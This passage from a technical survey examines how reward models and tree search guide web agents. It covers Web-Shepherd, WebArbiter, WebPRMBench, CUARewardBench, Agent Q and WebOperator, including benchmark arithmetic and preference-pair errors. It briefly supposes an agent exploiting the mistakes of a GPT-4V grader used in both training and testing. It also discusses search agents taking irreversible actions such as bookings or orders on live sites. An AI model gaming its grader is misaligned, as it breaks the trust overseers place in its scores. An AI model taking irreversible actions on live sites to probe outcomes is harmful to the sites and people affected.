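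WebStep has no session-dependent state, so it has no equivalent of the filter that resets when a session expires. Researchers could still use it to measure what is lost by shortening the history. They could collect moments when the reward model's input is the same but the recorded state differs, run the agent onward from each, and compare the success rates. A gap like the one between 0.9 and 0.1 would identify a fact the input needs to include.

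## Judging an action from the page without running it

Most of the step values discussed so far come from letting the agent continue and seeing whether it succeeds. A reward model can also judge a proposed action before the agent carries it out, based on the task, the current page and what the model has learned about websites. This avoids side effects on the site, such as sending a restaurant a test booking.

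### Judging the decision or the result

In the booking example, requesting the Friday slot (A) has a step value of 0.66, and opening the calendar first (B) has a step value of 0.70. A judge who goes by the result will approve of A when the table is free and disapprove when it is taken. If the judge instead asks which action was better given what the agent knew at the time, the answer is B in both cases, so the label doesn't depend on the luck of a single run. One such judgment also replaces the roughly 2,200 rollouts needed to separate A from B by counting successes.

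In exchange, the label depends on how well the judge knows the site. Let $p$ be the judge's estimate of the chance that the slot is free. The judge then values A at

$$0.9\,p + 0.3\,(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.6\,p,$$

and ranks it above B if $p$ exceeds two thirds. The true chance is 0.6, so a judge that puts it at 0.7 will choose A on every page of this kind. Preference pairs from single rollouts are wrong 45% of the time here, but their errors cancel with enough data. The judge's error is the same in every label, so collecting more labels doesn't help. Asking the judge repeatedly doesn't help either if the estimate behind its answers stays at 0.7, because repetition only evens out differences between those answers.

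A judge also has to work out what the site will do next. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) assigns this to a second model, which predicts the page each proposed action would lead to. The judge receives this prediction along with the current page. The results were competitive with those of WebArbiter, the reward model of Zhang and colleagues. On a site that replies at random, however, a single predicted page could mislead the judge in the same way as a single run. The most likely reply to action A is an acceptance, which leads to a page worth 0.9, so a judge that considered only this page would choose A every time.

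### Web-Shepherd and its checklists

Kim and colleagues trained their reward model, Web-Shepherd, on human decisions. Annotators wrote tasks for 50 real websites, carried them out, and wrote code to check the result. After project managers discarded 15% of the data, 851 tasks remained. The dataset contains 9,473 human actions and 30,960 rejected alternatives from language models.

The paper describes this collection as 40,000 step-level preference pairs, but that figure is closer to the total number of actions (40,433) than to the number of pairs. Pairing every rejected action with the human's action on the same page gives about 31,000 pairs, and Zhang and colleagues, who trained on the same collection, report 30,000.

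Web-Shepherd first turns the task into a checklist of subgoals, usually three to five. GPT-4o wrote the training checklists, mostly from instructions alone, but for the annotated tasks it was also given the human's actions. These checklists were coarse. Setting two different filters, for example, became a single item, "filtering", so their order didn't matter. In use, Web-Shepherd writes the checklist from the instruction alone. One of its three most frequent errors is therefore to include a step that the site doesn't offer, such as filtering on a site without filters.

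For each proposed action, the model then writes a short comment and marks every item "Yes", "In Progress" or "No". The score uses the probabilities that the model assigns to these marks:

$$S = \frac{1}{KL} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \Big[ P_{kl}(\text{Yes}) + 0.5\, P_{kl}(\text{In Progress}) \Big],$$

where $L$ is the number of items and $K$ is the number of times the model repeats its assessment, which is five here.

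A checklist for the booking might have three items: find the restaurant, choose Friday at seven, and confirm the reservation. The agent has already found the restaurant. Suppose the model predicts with certainty that requesting the slot (A) completes the second item and starts the third, while opening the calendar (B) only starts the second. A then scores (1 + 1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.83 and B scores (1 + 0.5 + 0)/3 = 0.50. B scores lower even though it is more likely to end in a booking, because the score measures how far an action advances the checklist rather than its chance of success.

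Kim and colleagues trained the model with ordinary next-word prediction on the comments and marks. They also trained a 3B version with the pairwise Bradley-Terry loss, which did worse, especially on WebArena, whose sites the training data did not cover. They found that this version made little use of the checklist.

#### Results and cost

The test in which a judge must rank the human's action first among five has 776 steps from 220 tasks. The table gives accuracy per step rather than per task, so random guessing would score 20%. The Mind2Web column pools the three subsets.

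| Judge | Checklist | Mind2Web (707 steps), % correct | WebArena (69 steps), % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | none | 31 | 38 |
| GPT-4o | its own | 36 | 35 |
| GPT-4o | supplied by the researchers | 50 | 54 |
| Web-Shepherd 8B | its own | 77 | 94 |
| Web-Shepherd 8B | supplied by the researchers | 84 | 96 |

Web-Shepherd did far better than GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024. The supplied checklists raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 16 to 19 points, but most of this gain disappeared when GPT-4o wrote its own. An agent on a new task has no supplied checklist, so the rows where the judge writes its own are closer to actual use.

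Running Web-Shepherd cost about a tenth as much as using GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and about a hundredth as much as using GPT-4o. Kim and colleagues based these comparisons on a rental price of $1.19 an hour for one GPU and API prices at the time. Cost matters because the judge reads several candidates at every step. They estimated that a tree search with GPT-4o over the 812 WebArena tasks would cost about $14,000, or $17 per task.

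### WebArbiter and its principles

WebArbiter (Zhang et al., ICLR 2026) compares two proposed actions. It outputs a summary of the current state, a list of weighted criteria (called "principles" in the paper), a comparison of the two actions, and a verdict. The model writes new criteria for every comparison after reading the task and the page. For a GitLab task, it gave goal alignment a weight of 45%, a correct reference to the page element 25%, and efficiency 20%.

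The model writes the weights as part of its text, and no program adds them up. They total 90% in that example and 110% in another published one.

Training has two stages. In the first, o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, wrote model answers for about 10,000 pairs. WebArbiter learned to reproduce these answers, a procedure called distillation. If $x$ is the input and $j_1, \dots, j_n$ are the tokens of the teacher's answer, the loss for one example is

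$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} = -\sum_{l=1}^{n} \log p_\theta\big(j_l \mid x,\, j_1, \dots, j_{l-1}\big).$$

The second stage uses the remaining pairs, about 19,000 according to the release notes of Zhang and colleagues. WebArbiter now writes its own answers and receives a reward of $R = 1$ if its verdict matches the label and $R = -1$ if not. Training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{distill}}\big),$$

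where the KL term keeps the model close to its state after distillation. The algorithm, called GRPO, has the model answer each comparison seven times and reinforces the verdicts that did better than the average of the seven. If all seven are right or all seven are wrong, there is nothing to learn from that pair.

In this stage, a verdict counts as correct if it agrees with the human demonstrator. The reward does not depend on how the site would have responded, so luck has little effect on the labels, but the model inherits any habits the demonstrators shared. A matching verdict gets a reward of 1 even if the principles given for it are poor. The stated reasons can also differ from what decided the verdict, as the GitLab case with the wrong element number showed.

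### WebPRMBench: one accepted action among five

Zhang and colleagues built WebPRMBench to test such models. It has 1,150 states, each with one accepted and four rejected actions. Of the states, 707 come from Mind2Web, 201 from WebArena, 212 from WorkArena (business software for tasks such as IT support) and 30 from AssistantBench (research tasks on the open web).

The accepted actions come from the successful runs with the fewest steps, after annotators removed any remaining detours. For the rejected actions, the researchers sampled proposals from about ten language models, then used rules and manual review to remove any that might also have worked.

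Selecting the shortest successful run makes the labels depend on outcomes again. In the booking example, that run is one in which the agent requests the slot immediately and the table happens to be free. Opening the calendar first is the better decision, but it could never be the accepted action because it adds a step. The problem is small on sites that always respond in the same way, but it would be larger in a similar benchmark built from live booking sites.

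A judge can also learn a little from the type of action alone. Typing text makes up 20% of accepted actions and 8% of rejected ones, so a proposal to type is right nearly two times in five, compared with one in five for a random proposal.

#### Why 80% in pairs can mean 41% among five

WebPRMBench reports two scores. Pairwise accuracy is the share of the 4,600 pairs in which the judge prefers the accepted action. The stricter score, which Zhang and colleagues call Best-of-N accuracy, requires the judge to prefer the accepted action to all four rejected ones in the same state.

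If a judge gets 80% of pairs right and its errors are independent, it gets all four pairs in a state right $0.8^4 = 41\%$ of the time. The actual accuracy in choosing among five actions depends on how the errors are spread across states. With an error rate of $e$ per pair, it ranges from $1 - 4e$, when no two errors fall in the same state, to $1 - e$, when each affected state has four errors. For $e = 0.2$, the range is 20% to 80%.

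| Judge | Pairwise (%) | Among five (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.6 | 56.9 |
| GPT-4o | 83.7 | 60.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 81.7 | 61.0 |
| GPT-5 | 82.1 | 65.5 |
| Web-Shepherd 8B | 64.3 | 43.3 |
| WebArbiter 7B | 89.2 | 74.6 |
| WebArbiter 8B | 91.1 | 76.7 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini are almost equally accurate when comparing two actions, but GPT-5 leads by nearly nine points when choosing among five. GPT-5's errors are concentrated in fewer states, with about 2.1 wrong comparisons per affected state against 1.6 for GPT-4o-mini. Pairwise accuracy does not show this concentration, which benefits an agent that chooses among several proposed actions.

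The averages weight the four environments equally, so the 30 AssistantBench states count as much as the 707 from Mind2Web. Judging one more AssistantBench state correctly raises the average by 0.8 points. WebArbiter 7B leads GPT-5 by 9.1 points on average, and about three quarters of that lead comes from Mind2Web, the source of WebArbiter's training pairs. GPT-5 leads by 3 points on WebArena.

The general-purpose models in the table date from 2024 and 2025. *From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences* (September 2026) introduces a newer reward model, SurfPRM, whose training pairs are built from graphs of interactive page elements. The paper reports 86.3% in pairs and 68.3% among five with a 9B model, and higher average scores than WebArbiter on all six base models it compared. But 68.3% is below the 76.7% that Zhang and colleagues had already published. The WebArbiter baseline in the new comparison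 is also weaker than the published model. With the same 8B base model, it scores 60% among five on AssistantBench, where Zhang and colleagues reported 80%. The comparison supports the new training data under matched conditions, but it doesn't show that SurfPRM exceeds the best published score.

#### Which parts of the training matter

Zhang and colleagues trained several variants of the 7B model. The table shows accuracy among five.

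| Training | Mind2Web (%) | Average of four environments (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None, prompting only | 39.2 | 42.8 |
| Labels only, no reasoning | 60.9 | 55.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | 48.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, with principles in the prompt | 88.0 | 58.8 |
| Distillation only, 10,000 pairs | 63.4 | 60.3 |
| Distillation without principles, then reinforcement learning | 94.3 | 55.2 |
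| WebArbiter | 89.5 | 74.6 |

Reinforcement learning on its own more than doubled accuracy on Mind2Web but raised the average by less than 6 points, because accuracy fell on WebArena and AssistantBench. Distillation without principles gave the best result on Mind2Web but did much worse elsewhere. The full method scored about 5 points lower than that variant on Mind2Web but 19 points higher on average, which is the best evidence that explicit principles help.

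Distillation raised the average by 17.5 points over prompting, and reinforcement learning added another 14.3. That is a larger contribution than Zhang and colleagues suggest when they describe reinforcement learning as mainly an amplifier of what distillation has taught.

### Are checklists the problem?

Zhang and colleagues argue that checklists are brittle template matching, which fails when the layout or meaning of a page changes and rewards actions that only look right. One of their examples is a GitLab task to create a milestone, a dated target for a project. GitLab keeps milestones under "Issues", but Web-Shepherd's checklist included the item "Locate Milestone Creation Option in Project Information". When the agent could open either menu, Web-Shepherd gave partial credit for "Project information" and none for "Issues", so it chose the wrong one.

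This error comes from a false statement about GitLab in the checklist. An item that read "find where to create a milestone" would have allowed either menu, and Web-Shepherd's checklists were meant to be that coarse. Checklist quality also mattered for GPT-4o. Supplied checklists helped it a great deal, while its own helped little or not at all. Writing a good checklist requires knowledge of the site, but Web-Shepherd writes its checklists without looking at it. WebArbiter reads the page before writing its criteria, and this difference may matter more than whether the criteria are checklist items or principles.

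WebArbiter's 31-point lead over Web-Shepherd on WebPRMBench doesn't settle the question, because the two differ in many other respects. WebArbiter compares actions in pairs, while Web-Shepherd scores them one at a time. WebArbiter also had o3 as a teacher and was trained with reinforcement learning. Of these advantages, the "labels only" variant in the table above had only the pairwise format. It used neither a checklist nor principles and still averaged 55.8%, 12.5 points more than Web-Shepherd. On Mind2Web, however, Web-Shepherd beat that variant by 13 points. Web-Shepherd's weakness therefore appears on sites unlike those in its training data, which is consistent with the charge of brittleness but doesn't show that the checklist causes it.

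Web-Shepherd's scores also differ sharply between the two benchmarks. In the test by Kim and colleagues, using checklists it wrote itself, it chose the human's action in 94% of 69 WebArena steps. It was right in 44% of the 201 WebArena states in WebPRMBench. WebPRMBench takes its rejected actions from a wider range of models, which may make them harder to tell from the accepted one. That alone is unlikely to explain a 50-point gap, so Web-Shepherd may also have run under less favourable conditions in the second test.

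A fair test would train a checklist model with the same teacher and the same reinforcement learning, and show it the page before it writes its list.

### From better verdicts to finished tasks

Both groups also used their models to guide an agent on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on self-hosted sites. At each step the agent proposes five actions and carries out the one the reward model selects. Web-Shepherd scores all five, while WebArbiter runs a knockout tournament in which the best action needs to win at most three comparisons, rather than the four required in WebPRMBench.

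The percentages that Zhang and colleagues give for their own runs fit 155 tasks, while the rows they took from Kim and colleagues cover 165. They also average over five categories of site. Counting tasks instead gives these success rates:

| Reward model | Agent: GPT-4o-mini | Agent: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% (39 of 165) | 31.5% (52 of 165) |
| GPT-4o-mini, in Kim and colleagues' test | 24.2% (40 of 165) | 26.7% (44 of 165) |
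| GPT-4o-mini, in Zhang and colleagues' test | 24.5% (38 of 155) | 32.3% (50 of 155) |
| Web-Shepherd 8B | 34.5% (57 of 165) | 39.4% (65 of 165) |
| WebArbiter 7B | 40.6% (63 of 155) | 46.5% (72 of 155) |

WebArbiter raised the success rate of both agents by 15 to 17 percentage points, about three standard errors. GPT-4o-mini with WebArbiter did better than GPT-4o alone. GPT-4o-mini gained almost nothing from judging its own proposals, and without a checklist its success rate fell to 15.8%.

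WebArbiter leads Web-Shepherd by 6 to 7 points, with a standard error of about 5.5, so the lead could easily be chance. The two tests of GPT-4o-mini as a judge for GPT-4o, which used different prompts and task sets, also ended 6 points apart. WebArbiter and Web-Shepherd were 31 points apart on the benchmark, so most of that difference did not carry over to the final task results.

Some of this loss is expected. WebPRMBench always includes exactly one accepted action, but five proposals from a real agent may all be good, all be bad, or all be the same click, in which case the judge's choice makes little difference. The benchmark's states also all come from successful runs, while an agent acting on its own often reaches states outside those runs.

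Guidance from a reward model can also lower an agent's success rate. On the GitLab tasks, none of the three reward models improved on GPT-4o's own choices. GPT-4o succeeded in 18 of 32 tasks without help and in 15 of 32 with Web-Shepherd. With WebArbiter the rate stayed about the same, at 17 of 30. *From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences* reports that the rate fell from 56.25% to 41.18% with its own reward model. The size of that fall is very uncertain, because with at most 32 GitLab tasks, 41.18% can only be 7 successes in 17.

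Kim and colleagues also had the agent read Web-Shepherd's comment and revise its action whenever the score dropped from one step to the next. This raised the number of tasks GPT-4o-mini completed from 39 to 46, compared with 57 when it chose among five proposals.

### Judging steps on a desktop

For desktop programs, the main test is *CUARewardBench* (Lin, Tan, Qin and colleagues, October 2025). It uses recorded runs from seven agent models on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in programs such as LibreOffice, Chrome and the image editor GIMP. Human annotators labelled 272 whole runs (139 successes and 133 failures) and 346 single steps (182 good and 164 bad).

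These labels, unlike those for Web-Shepherd, judge the result. A step counts as correct if

$$\Pr(\text{success} \mid o_{t+1}, a_t) > \Pr(\text{success} \mid o_t),$$

where $o_{t+1}$ is the screen after the action. On the booking site, requesting the slot would be correct whenever the table was free (0.9 against 0.68) and incorrect whenever it was taken (0.3 against 0.68). On a desktop, where the same click nearly always has the same effect, this definition causes far less trouble. The judges also see the screen after the action, so the benchmark measures how well they recognise a mistake that the agent has already made. Predicting the mistake beforehand should be harder.

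Annotators chose the steps rather than sampling them at random, picking good actions that were not obvious and bad actions that looked reasonable. They also included bad steps from successful runs and good steps from failed ones, so a judge can't simply infer the label from how the run ended.

The best single judge was GLM-4.5V, an open vision-language model with 106 billion parameters. The researchers tried it with different prompts, which also differed in how much of the run it saw:

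| Judging task | Good cases approved (%) | Bad cases approved (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A step, seeing the run up to its result | 89.0 | 55.5 | 67.9 |
| A step, seeing the whole run | 66.1 | 32.3 | 66.9 |
| A whole run | 92.8 | 29.3 | 82.0 |

Approving every step would give an accuracy of 52.6%. When GLM-4.5V was given only the run so far, it approved more than half of the bad steps. When it was also given what happened later, it rejected more of both the good and the bad steps, and its accuracy did not improve. Lin and colleagues attribute this strictness to the wider view, but the prompt for whole runs also includes instructions to identify redundant steps and the first error, which may encourage fault-finding.

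Training a model to operate computers did not reliably make it a better judge. GUI-Owl-32B scored lower than Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the general model it was trained from, in all four comparisons. The gaps ranged from 0.1 to 4.5 points, mostly within the margin of error. The 7B version beat its own starting model in every comparison. Lin and colleagues suggest that the training adds knowledge of software but weakens general reasoning, and that this hurts the larger model more because its general reasoning was stronger to begin with.

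They also examined 53 errors that GLM-4.5V made when judging whole runs:

| Type of error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 19 | The judge saw that the decimal separator was set correctly, then argued itself out of it |
| Reading the screen | 16 | It missed that the last few characters had no strike-through |
| Understanding the action | 9 | It overlooked a click on "OK" |
| Missing knowledge | 8 | It accepted a magnified screen when the task was to enlarge the text |
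| Fact not on the screen | 1 | It could not see whether an image file was under 600 KB |

The error about the magnified screen is similar to misjudging how fast tables sell out. GLM-4.5V did not know that Ubuntu has separate settings for magnification and text size, so it would probably make the same mistake in every run of that task. Lin and colleagues say that marking the position of each click on the screenshot would remove many of the action errors. A script that reads the file would check its size better than any judge of screenshots.

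Their remedy is to combine three judgements from two models and different prompts, and to accept a verdict only if all three agree. This gave a verdict on 65% of whole runs, and 92% of those verdicts were right. It gave a verdict on only 45% of single steps, and 83% of those were right. Someone filtering recorded runs for training can discard those without a verdict, but an agent in the middle of a task still has to choose an action.

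## Tree search guided by the agent's own critique

Agent Q (Putta et al., August 2024) obtains step scores without human labels, whereas Web-Shepherd and WebArbiter learned from human decisions. The agent's base model ranks the actions it has proposed, a tree search tries some of them on the site, and the agent trains on a mixture of the ranking and the search results. Putta and colleagues describe their work as the first to combine tree search with preference training in a realistic agent setting, though others had already done so in mathematics.

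### How Agent Q searches a website

The search is a form of Monte Carlo tree search. Each node is a page together with the agent's shortened history, and each branch is an action. When the search reaches a new page, the policy samples $K$ possible actions. A critic then picks the one that seems most useful for the task. The program removes that action from the list and asks the critic again, until every action has a rank. Ranking five actions takes four queries, because the last action needs none. The critic is the same language model that the policy started from, prompted to judge instead of act.

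The search chooses which action to try using the formula

$$a_t = \arg\max_{i \le K}\left[\,Q(h_t, a_t^{(i)}) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log N(h_t)}{1 + N(h_{t+1})}}\;\right].$$

$Q$ is the average result so far of runs through this action. $N(h_t)$ counts visits to the current page, $N(h_{t+1})$ counts visits to the page the action leads to, and $c$ sets the strength of the second term. That term is large for actions the search has rarely tried, so a few early failures don't rule out an action permanently. All values start at zero, so the formula alone cannot distinguish between untried actions, and the critic's ranking guides the choice among them.

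The browser carries out the chosen action. From the new page, the policy continues to the end of the task and receives a grade $R$ of 1 or 0. The search then updates every action on the path, from the last one back to the first:

$$Q \leftarrow \frac{Q\,N + R}{N + 1}, \qquad N \leftarrow N + 1.$$

Take the restaurant's page from the booking example, and set $c = 1$. The search has requested the Friday slot (A) five times with three successes, and opened the calendar (B) twice with one success. The page has seven visits, so the scores are

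$$A:\; 0.60 + \sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 7}{6}} = 1.17, \qquad B:\; 0.50 + \sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 7}{3}} = 1.31.$$

The search tries B, although A has the better average. If the run succeeds, B's average rises to $(0.50 \times 2 + 1)/3 = 0.67$. The average for the earlier click that opened the restaurant's page also rises, from 4/7 to 5/8. B's score stays above A's, so the search tries B again. If the run fails, B's average drops to 0.33 and the search returns to A.

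### From search results to training pairs

After the search, each action has an average from the tree, $\tilde{Q}$, and a value based on the critic's ranking, $\hat{Q}_{\text{critic}}$. Agent Q combines the two:

$$Q = \alpha\,\tilde{Q} + (1-\alpha)\,\hat{Q}_{\text{critic}}.$$

Two actions tried on the same page form a preference pair if their combined values differ by at least a threshold $\theta$. Putta and colleagues don't specify how a rank becomes a number. Suppose first place counts as 1 and second place as 0, with $\alpha = 0.5$. After the successful run above, the tree's average values are 0.67 for B and 0.60 for A. If the critic ranks B first, the combined values are 0.83 for B and 0.30 for A. If it ranks A first, they are 0.33 for B and 0.80 for A, so A becomes the preferred action. With these weights, the critic's ranking determines which action is preferred unless the two averages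 differ by a full point. The ranking has less influence when more actions are proposed, because neighbouring ranks are then closer in value.

The policy then trains on the pairs with DPO, the method Choudhury also used. If $a^w$ is the preferred action and $a^l$ the other one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(a^w \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^w \mid h_t)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a^l \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^l \mid h_t)}\right)\right].$$

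Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy that generated the data. Agent Q stores this policy's probabilities with the runs, so it doesn't need to keep a second copy of the model in memory during training. The critic is not trained, though Putta and colleagues expect that training it would help.

### Results in the shop and on the booking site

The first experiments used WebShop, with 1,087 test tasks. The starting model, xLAM, was a fine-tuned version of Mixtral 8x7B and succeeded in 28.6% of them. Adding search at test time raised this to 48.4% without further training, and search with the trained Agent Q model reached 50.5%. Average human performance was 50.0%. When both models use search, Agent Q leads xLAM by 2.1 points, which is about one standard error, so nearly all of the demonstrated gain comes from search.

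Search helped so much partly because the trained agents almost always chose the best match on the first page of results and rarely clicked through to the next. For the agent trained on preferences between whole runs, the paper reports a success rate of 40.6% in the text and 37.5% in a figure caption. Training on step preferences added 0.9 percentage points to that agent's success rate. Putta and colleagues attribute the small gain to WebShop's short runs, which average 6.8 steps.

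The second set of experiments used OpenTable, a live booking site where a task takes 13.9 steps on average. xLAM completed none of the bookings, so the researchers switched to Llama 3 70B.

| Agent on OpenTable | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, untrained | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 62.6 |
| Llama 3 70B, fine-tuned on 600 successful runs | 67.2 |
| Then trained on preferences between whole runs | 71.8 |
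| Or trained on step preferences from search values alone | 75.2 |
| Or trained on step preferences from search values and critique (Agent Q) | 81.7 |
| Fine-tuned agent with search at use | 84.3 |
| Agent Q with search at use | 95.4 |

Imitating successful runs, which used no step scores, accounted for 49 of the 63 percentage points gained in training. Training on step preferences from search gained 3.4 points more than training on preferences between whole runs, and adding the critique gained another 6.5. The paper doesn't give the number of test bookings. If there were 200, the difference between two success rates near 75% would have a standard error of about 4 points, so the critique's contribution would be plausible but uncertain.

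GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, graded the bookings from a condensed history and the final screenshot. It checked the date and time, the party size, the user's details, and whether the agent had clicked to complete the reservation. The researchers chose it because it agreed better with human checks than Llama did. But GPT-4V was the judge in both training and testing, so an agent that learned to exploit its mistakes would also score well on the test.

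The results with test-time search may also depend on grades that a deployed agent wouldn't have. The update formula uses the final grade of every attempt, and the paper mentions no substitute for it at test time. If the search received those grades during testing, it could learn that an attempt had failed and try something else. A deployed agent would need its own judge to do this. It also couldn't complete bookings just to test them, since a successful attempt includes the click that makes the reservation.

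### Preference pairs that point the wrong way

Putta and colleagues support their training method with a theorem. It assumes that $a^w$ is preferred to $a^l$ with probability $\sigma\big(Q(h_t,a^w) - Q(h_t,a^l)\big)$, where $Q$ gives the correct values. DPO then leads to the same policy as reinforcement learning with those values. Under this assumption, A (0.66) should win 49% of its comparisons with B (0.70). In Agent Q's pairs, however, the action with the higher estimate always wins if the gap is large enough.

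When each action is run once, A wins about 45% of the pairs with different outcomes and B wins the other 55%. Training can tolerate the pairs that wrongly favour A if it has enough pairs overall. With $\beta = 0.1$, a policy that initially chose each action half the time would learn to choose B 86% of the time. With only 100 of these pairs, though, there is about a 15% chance that A wins most of them.

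Averaging more runs reduces the errors only if each run repeats the action. Agent Q's tree takes each action once and continues later runs from the resulting page, so A's average approaches either 0.9 or 0.3 instead of its expected value of 0.66. A ranks above B in 60% of the trees.

| Runs per action | Wrong pairs, action repeated in every run | Wrong pairs, all runs continue from the first page |
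|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% |
| 10 | 41% | 54% |
| 100 | 26% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 60% |

The percentages leave out ties. In the right-hand column, more search makes the training data worse. If 60% of the pairs favour A, the same training makes the policy choose A 98% of the time. If the refusal comes from a hidden fact, replaying the request doesn't help either.

The threshold $\theta$ helps in some cases. With 100 fresh runs per action, a threshold of 0.1 would reduce the share of wrong pairs from 26% to 9%, though only 22% of comparisons would produce a pair. With fixed pages and many runs, A leads by 0.2 when the table is free and trails by 0.4 when it is taken, so a threshold of 0.3 would keep only the pairs that favour B, which are correct. But if tables were free 90% of the time, A would be the better action, worth 0.84, and the same threshold would still keep only the pairs that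 favour B, which would then be wrong.

The theorem's rule works much better with fixed pages because it preserves the size of the gap. A would win 55% of comparisons after an acceptance and 40% after a refusal. Averaged over all trees, A would win 49%, almost exactly the right share. Developers could therefore sample the direction of each pair using the rule's probability, or train on the numerical gap. They could also give the tree a separate branch for each page that can follow an action, and average the branches weighted by how often each page appears. That requires many bookings or a site that can be reset.

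#### What the critique can correct

The critic ranks actions before the site responds, so luck doesn't affect its ranking. Suppose again that there are two actions and one run of each, but weight the search slightly more than the critic, with $\alpha = 0.6$ and a threshold of 0.1. The outcomes determine which action is preferred whenever they differ, and the critic decides the 56% of comparisons that would otherwise tie. If the critic prefers B on 80% of such pages, 31% of all pairs are wrong, down from 45%. The critic has to prefer B on at least 55% of these pages to reduce the error rate.

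A critic that estimates the chance of a free table at 70% instead of 60% would rank A higher everywhere, and 76% of the pairs would be wrong. The policy started from the same model and probably makes the same error, so the critique would reinforce it. Only the outcomes can correct this error, which is a reason not to give the critic most of the weight.

There is little evidence that self-critique helps on its own. In the test of Web-Shepherd, GPT-4o-mini gained almost nothing from judging its own proposals. In Agent Q, adding the critique to search values worked better than using search values alone, but the OpenTable comparison included no version trained on the critique without search. The results therefore support combining the two, but don't show how good the critique's rankings were by themselves.

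### Going back on a live site

A tree search often has to return to an earlier page to try another action. A program can reset a self-hosted site and repeat the clicks that led to that page, as an earlier tree-search agent by Koh and colleagues (2024) did. It can't reset a live site, and repeating the clicks there may lead somewhere else. The second restaurant in a list may now be a different one, or a pop-up may cover the button. If each click has a 95% chance of producing the same page as before, ten clicks reproduce the original page about 60% of the time.

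Some actions also prevent the search from returning to an earlier state. Once an agent has placed an order, pressing the back button shows the old page but doesn't cancel the order. Any scores the search computed for other actions on that page then apply to a state that no longer exists.

WebOperator, a search system that Dihan and colleagues released in December 2025, separates temporary state, such as scroll position, open tabs and unsent form entries, from persistent state, such as server data and browser cookies. It treats actions that change only temporary state as safe and actions that change persistent state as destructive.

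WebOperator checks whether an action is destructive both before and after executing it. Before execution, it flags most button clicks and uses of the Enter key as potentially destructive, but exempts buttons with labels such as "back" or "search", buttons that open a pop-up, and ordinary links. After execution, it examines the requests that the browser sent. GET requests normally fetch data, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests usually change it. The second check confirmed only about 37% of the flagged actions as destructive. Neither check catches every destructive action. For example, the paper lists logging out as destructive, but the first check would classify it as safe on a site where the logout control is an ordinary link.

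When WebOperator confirms a destructive action, it discards all earlier pages and makes the current page the new root of the tree. The search continues from there. Before that point, it returns to earlier pages in four steps:

1. It looks for the nearest checkpoint, a page with its own address that stays the same when the browser reloads it.
2. It opens this address in a parallel tab and repeats the remaining clicks and entries there.
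3. It compares each page with the one it stored on the first visit. The comparison covers the element it is about to use and that element's surroundings, so an unrelated change elsewhere does not matter.
4. If a page differs, it closes the tab and chooses another action. If everything matches, the parallel tab becomes the main one.

The parallel tab protects the agent's place on the site, but both tabs use the same server, so repeating a click in the parallel tab can still change the server's data. The comparison also covers only visible content. A restaurant's page can look exactly as it did five minutes ago even if another guest has since booked the last table.

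#### Which action WebOperator tries first

WebOperator uses a language model to score the proposed actions against a checklist, as Web-Shepherd does, but it doesn't always choose the highest-scoring action. It normally tries safe actions before destructive ones, and it waits before accepting a proposal to stop. In the booking example, requesting the slot would be destructive and opening the calendar safe, so WebOperator would open the calendar first, even though a checklist gives the request a higher score. That is the better choice here, but if another guest were about to take the table, the agent would lose it by following the same rule.

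WebOperator also merges equivalent proposals and adds their scores. In the paper's example, two versions of one action, each scored 0.4, outrank a different action scored 0.5. The merged score depends partly on how often the policy proposes an action, so it is no longer an estimate of success. Even with perfect step values of 0.66 for action A and 0.70 for action B, A would outrank B by 1.32 to 0.70 if the policy proposed A twice and B once.

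#### Results on WebArena and real sites

With GPT-4o and a limit of twenty search steps, WebOperator completed 54.6% of the 812 WebArena tasks. This fell to 42.7% with a limit of ten steps and 24.4% with five. Previously reported success rates for other tree-search agents using GPT-4o were 19.2% (Koh and colleagues), 35.8% (Branch-and-Browse) and 37.2% (WebPilot). The reported rate for ScribeAgent, which doesn't use tree search, was 53.0%.

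These comparisons don't isolate the search method. Dihan and colleagues took the other figures from the original papers, which used different prompts and search budgets. WebOperator also retrieves examples from a collection of past runs on WebArena's own sites. The researchers' test of individual components, on 155 tasks, is more informative:

| Version of WebOperator | Tasks completed | Success (%) |
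|---|---|---|
| One valid action per step | 83 | 53.5 |
| Several varied actions per step, no tree search | 85 | 54.8 |
| With simple tree search | 80 | 51.6 |
| With handling of destructive actions and checkpoints | 80 | 51.6 |
| With the new rule for choosing actions | 91 | 58.7 |
| With checks in a parallel tab (full system) | 93 | 60.0 |

Simple tree search completed five fewer tasks than the version without tree search. The full system completed eight more than the version without tree search, a difference of 5.2 percentage points with a standard error of about 5.6 if the results are independent. Most of the full system's improvement over simple tree search came from ranking actions by type as well as score. Checking the replay in a parallel tab added only two tasks, but WebArena's sites are self-hosted and change little on their own, so there were few changes for the checks to detect.

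About 40% of the successful runs on the full benchmark returned to an earlier page at least once. Some of those tasks might have been solvable without going back.

Dihan and colleagues also tested WebOperator on real websites, using 129 tasks from the WebVoyager benchmark. It completed 63.6% of them, compared with 48.8% for AgentOccam, an agent without tree search. The lead of 19 tasks is more than two standard errors. However, 83 of the tasks came from Wolfram Alpha, Hugging Face, arXiv and Google Search, where agents mostly look things up. Only two came from Booking and one from Amazon. The test shows that the search can work on live pages, but it provides little evidence about tasks with irreversible actions.

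Dihan and colleagues acknowledge that on highly dynamic sites the replay may fail every time. WebOperator then never backtracks and moves from one page to the next, as an agent without tree search would.

### Looking ahead in a simulated site

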